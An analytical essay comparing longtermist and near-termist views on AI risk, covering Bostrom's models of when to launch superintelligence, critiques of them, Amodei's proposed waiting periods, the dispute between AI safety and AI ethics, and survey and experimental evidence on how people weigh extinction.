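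Bostrom's preferred advice is to build AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It comes from another model, in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists and researchers can study the real system. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until AGI arrives. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the following year, before dropping back to 5%. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to wait about nine months after AGI arrives before deploying it. If people could also bring AGI forward, they should build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years, deploying it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

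Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off is a reason to launch AI sooner, because the old and the sick have little time to wait and the poor have less to lose. Jones similarly found that people with low consumption should be more willing to gamble. For near-termists who care most about global poverty, the same concern that makes them doubt AI safety spending could therefore also make them want AI faster. Bostrom considers the opposing view that a life of about 70 years is already full, which would favour a longer wait, but thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

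Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". It leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. No one can simply choose a launch date, and a pause might come too early to be useful, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. In the comments on the paper's forum copy, Bostrom added that he wouldn't argue the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also said it could be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable.

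### Would people agree to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can disown the reckless conclusions while policymakers act on them. Häggström also thinks Bostrom is wrong about what existing people want. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom also has none showing that people would accept the gamble.

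Häggström also objects on grounds of consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom told another critic that a patient can have the final say about an operation and still want someone to analyse the trade-offs. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but superintelligence would affect everyone, including people who refuse. A majority vote against building it would also override a dying person who wants to take the chance.

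On the forum, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours speed, so concern for relatives might roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but many people also want grandchildren and want humanity to continue after them. Since people alive today have these wishes, a person-affecting view can count them, at least if it counts what people want as well as how long and how well they live.

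Even a weak wish to help future generations changes the answer a lot. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, which cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6% and life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008. Another commenter doubted that people care this much, and pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. But someone who doesn't care about the far future could still refuse to risk their life for a chance of living to 1,000.

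Other commenters questioned the 1,400-year lifespan. Bostrom's calculations give the longer life to everyone, and one critic asked what would happen if only some 3,000 billionaires got it. The average person's life expectancy would then barely change, and nearly everyone would have taken the risk for nothing. Bostrom replied that he chose 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, and that in the fuller models even a lifespan of a billion years wouldn't make immediate launch best in every case. His reply addresses whether the number is too low or too high, but not who would get the longer life.

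Bostrom also models the possibility that people live longer without superintelligence. In the scenario with AGI five years away, if medicine cut the death rate to 0.07% by the time AGI arrived, the best pause for a 50% starting risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. A critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom gave no estimate in reply, but agreed that if people became safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

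### Two kinds of accelerationist

Accelerationists argued that faster AI progress would save present lives well before Bostrom's paper. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called the resulting deaths "a form of murder". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published a few months earlier, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Anyone who believes that doesn't have to choose between present and future people, since faster progress looks good for both. Longtermists who disagree with Andreessen about speed do so mostly because they think the risk is real.

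It is often hard to tell whether an accelerationist thinks the risk is small or thinks it is worth taking. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which is compatible with either view. A commenter who welcomed Bostrom's paper in 2026 was clearer about the trade-off, writing that pausing AI would probably do "grave harm to billions of currently living people" by delaying medical progress, and that speculation about what might happen in millions of years shouldn't outweigh that harm.

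In 2022, MacAskill feared that supporters recruited through their own fear of death would reason much as that commenter does. In Bostrom's models, launching at once is best for people alive today if the risk from AI is 5% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. A longtermist would gladly wait decades to remove most of that risk. More evidence about AI wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on the risk.

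### The waiting period proposed in 2026

Someone can badly want AI's benefits and still favor slowing it down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. In the same essay, he called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up.

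*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. It proposed instead that companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic promised to try a wait of 14 days.

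Like Bostrom's pause, Amodei's proposal gives researchers time to study a finished model before the next dangerous step. In Bostrom's model, the most productive phase of safety research lasts about four months, not much longer than Amodei's 90 days. But Amodei's pause would come after every major advance and restrict only the use of the new model in AI research, whereas Bostrom's comes once, after AGI exists, and delays its deployment. Amodei's would therefore slow the approach to AGI, which Bostrom would rather speed up.

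*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long the waiting period would delay AI, assuming that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model. The median delay is about two months for AI that fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

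Häggström was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculated that if six more generations of models remain before humans lose control, Anthropic's 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He also criticised Amodei for making the longer wait conditional on competitors doing the same, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz challenged the premise that careful work can make the risks very small, which he thought Amodei had asserted without argument.

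None of these objections depends on future generations. At 170,000 deaths a day, a three-month delay loses at most about 15 million lives, so to be worthwhile for people who count only present lives, it has to cut extinction risk by only about 0.2 percentage points. A five-year delay could lose 310 million lives and would have to cut the risk by nearly four points. Someone who puts the risk at 50% might well accept a five-year delay, but someone who puts it at 3% couldn't, even if the delay removed the risk completely. A longtermist who also puts the risk at 3% still could.

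## Do the two camps want the same AI problems worked on?

Two people who agree about money and speed may still want different work done. One may worry about whose values will govern the world in a thousand years, and the other about software that rejects job applicants today.

### Longtermists who look beyond survival

In 2022, MacAskill worried that humanity might survive but the future might still go badly. He developed this concern in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, two of them written with Fin Moorhouse. He models the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the probability that we avoid an existential catastrophe this century, including a takeover by misaligned AI. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we avoid one, as a share of the best future we could feasibly reach.

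The opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, gives an example in which Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, figures close to MacAskill's own view. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

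This compares complete solutions to the two problems, but nobody can completely solve either. MacAskill thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve and calls this the strongest objection. He claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

The essay suggests prioritising work to stop a small group from using AI to concentrate power, and to give AI good values of its own as well as making it accept correction. MacAskill also wants better decisions about who governs space and what rights digital beings should have. Much of this stems from the fear of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes permanent. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that values could lock in, but doubt that longtermist ones would, because people favour themselves and those close to them.

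Near-termists will share some of these priorities. An AI-backed dictatorship would oppress people alive today, so they also have reason to prevent one. But space governance matters mostly to people who won't be born for centuries. Digital minds might exist within a decade or two, but on a person-affecting view it's no loss if nobody creates happy ones. Present people would also settle for much less than the best feasible future. MacAskill thinks a world without today's obvious flaws might still fall far short of that future, but someone with 40 years left to live would be delighted with it.

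A near-termist who accepts Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans might also put flourishing first, but would want medical research and wouldn't care much about who settles other galaxies.

MacAskill expects the world to neglect flourishing more than survival, because most people already want to avoid a catastrophe that could kill them and their families. He treats this as a reason for longtermists to work on flourishing instead. If he is right, each near-termist who starts working on extinction risk makes it slightly less urgent for a longtermist to do the same. The two camps could then agree about the danger and still work on different problems.

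### Is extinction a special case?

Another argument brings longtermists closer to near-termists. Longtermists usually argue for putting extinction first by assuming that the population would eventually recover from any lesser catastrophe. Alexandrie and Eden tested this assumption against standard economic models of population in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), a working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They granted that adding good lives makes the world better.

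Extinction would mean losing 100% of present lives and 100% of all present and future lives, so the ratio of the second share to the first is 1. If the population recovers from a smaller catastrophe, the ratio is below 1, and a longtermist does better to work on preventing extinction.

But suppose a war destroys half the world's people and half its land, factories and machines. Each survivor has as much to work with as before, earns the same wage and, in these models, has the same number of children. The population then stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1 again.

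If the catastrophe kills people but leaves everything else intact, whether the population recovers depends on the model. In Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population, so the survivors have more to live on and their numbers recover. If social norms determine family size, the population never catches up with where it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility, the proportional shortfall can even grow.

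These models would have to hold for a very long time, and survivors of an AI catastrophe might not control enough of the economy for any of the models to apply. The comparison also assumes that governments already divide their spending on risks in a way that makes sense for people alive today, which Shulman and Thornley's work gives reason to doubt. Even so, longtermists have some reason to care about an AI disaster that kills half of humanity as a near-termist would, roughly in proportion to the number of deaths.

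### Whose interests does talk of extinction serve?

Many scholars of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, think talk of extinction is part of the problem. They are near-termists, but not the kind Alexander and Nanda hoped to recruit.

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited a 2021 critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They said the harms of AI are "real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it, and they wanted regulators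 to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

When asked that year about dangers such as biometric surveillance, FLI co-founder Max Tegmark replied that extinction isn't in the very distant future and that other issues stop mattering once everyone is dead. This is the argument from present lives, but it didn't end the dispute, because the critics doubt that the catastrophe is coming and think the attention it gets is already harming people.

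Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI", whose major donors included the Musk Foundation. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the people behind it talk about "safety" to avoid accountability for the harm their systems do.

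We can't judge whether AI will kill people by who gains from the belief. But who gains is a reason to be careful about letting AI companies define the danger, and people who fear extinction should be just as careful. Gebru and Torres also urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead of AGI, because researchers can make such systems safe. Many people who fear extinction would be relieved if companies took that advice.

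### Has the money gone elsewhere?

The claim that work on existential risk takes resources from work on present harms is easier to test, though nobody has tested it well. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5–7% of the total. At the main technical conferences, where most ethics papers also appear, their share fell to 4.2% in 2025.

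Ethics research grew, but safety research grew much faster and overtook it. Paper counts can't show whether the ethics field would have had more money if nobody had worried about extinction. Of the new safety papers, 72% are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave well, rather than about catastrophes. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers are on AI control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. However, safety researchers also publish a lot outside conferences, which this count leaves out.

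Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence about whose harm counts. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers names Black communities. The same gap appears in AI companies' published policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without safeguards. Most have triggers for help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. These policies determine what companies test for, so the gap supports the critics' complaint about priorities, though it doesn't show that one field took the other's money.

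### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes and disputes this line. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk makes people care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

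The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was the closest any result came to showing a distraction. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third study found no such effect. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

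This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about bias. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a foundation has to divide a fixed budget and a legislature can pass only so many laws. The experiments also didn't follow journalists or officials through years of headlines about extinction. So they can't show whether talk of extinction has changed what governments regulate or donors fund.

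Campaigners may have tactical reasons to talk about present harms anyway. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the advocacy group Seismic Foundation, argue that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They think people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

### What would help with both?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) made some of the same recommendations as the pause letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, both called for "provenance and watermarking systems", which help people tell real media from synthetic.

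Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers in both fields want to know what data went into AI systems, how the systems reach their decisions and whether the usual tests measure the right things. Both also work on audits, malicious use and the lack of international coordination. A law that gave independent auditors access to AI models would therefore help both camps. Auditors could check whether a model discriminates against Black applicants and whether it helps people make biological weapons.

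The two camps would still argue about what the law should make companies test. Their measures can also conflict. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, so a measure meant to make a model safer can add to the discrimination that ethics scholars study. With open-weight models, which anyone can download, ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable, while safety researchers focus on how people could misuse them.

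Few researchers have tried to work this out. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4% of the papers didn't engage with the tension between the fields, and only 59 both engaged with it and brought the two sets of concerns together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, also describes two groups with fragile links.

### What do effective altruists put first?

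AI risk and global health are now joint top priorities within effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) summarises the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people rated how much of the movement's resources each cause should get. Around 70% rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about the same share did so for global health and poverty, so at least two in five must have rated both that highly. AI risk was the top priority for 35%, and global health for 30%.

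Respondents to the survey also said how they would divide the movement's resources between broad categories. On average, they gave about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist work and 24% to near-term work for animals. The most involved members gave 39% to longtermist work and 30% to near-term work for humans, while less involved members gave 30% to longtermist work and 46% to near-term work for humans. In the 2022 survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents had only a longtermist cause at the top of their list, and 13% only a near-termist one.

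People who rated AI risk highly gave almost twice as much to the longtermist category as others did. But the survey's label for that category included global catastrophic risks, so someone who fears for their own children might have chosen it too. In a separate question, people who agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good still tended to rate AI risk higher.

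Agreement with that statement was about neutral on average, with respondents divided into two camps. It had dropped slightly since 2022, while the average rating of AI risk rose over the same two years. Longtermism can't easily explain that rise, but the argument from present lives might.

### Do most people think extinction is uniquely bad?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) gave members of the public a version of Parfit's thought experiment. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and then said which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the one from 80% dead to extinction. Someone who thinks mainly about the deaths should pick the first step, and someone who thinks mainly about the lost future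 should pick the second. The table gives the share who picked the second and so found extinction uniquely bad.

| What participants read | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
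| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Most people first react as near-termists do, because they think of the victims. When the victims are zebras, more people notice the loss of the species. When people are told that survival would lead to a long and much better future, a clear majority side with Parfit. But they are told that this future has no war, crime or sadness, so their answers don't show how they would judge the uncertain future we face. The last column comes from only 65 people, who all called existential risk their most important cause, and it predates Alexander's and Nanda's posts.

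More recent work suggests that the deaths alone don't make extinction most people's top priority either. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of Americans surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

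In the sample that did the ranking, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 5%, and 77% of people put it at 1% or more, so a belief that extinction is impossible doesn't explain the ranking. Nanda's argument started from a 1% chance of extinction from AI alone, so many of these people may already accept something close to its main premise, but they don't draw its conclusion. The median American participant said extinction would have to be 30% likely to deserve top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

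Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's minds. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority, then asked the same about human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but those participants didn't rank extinction any higher against other issues. The researchers gave another group 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes, as Nanda and Alexander do. The training didn't change the group's priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.
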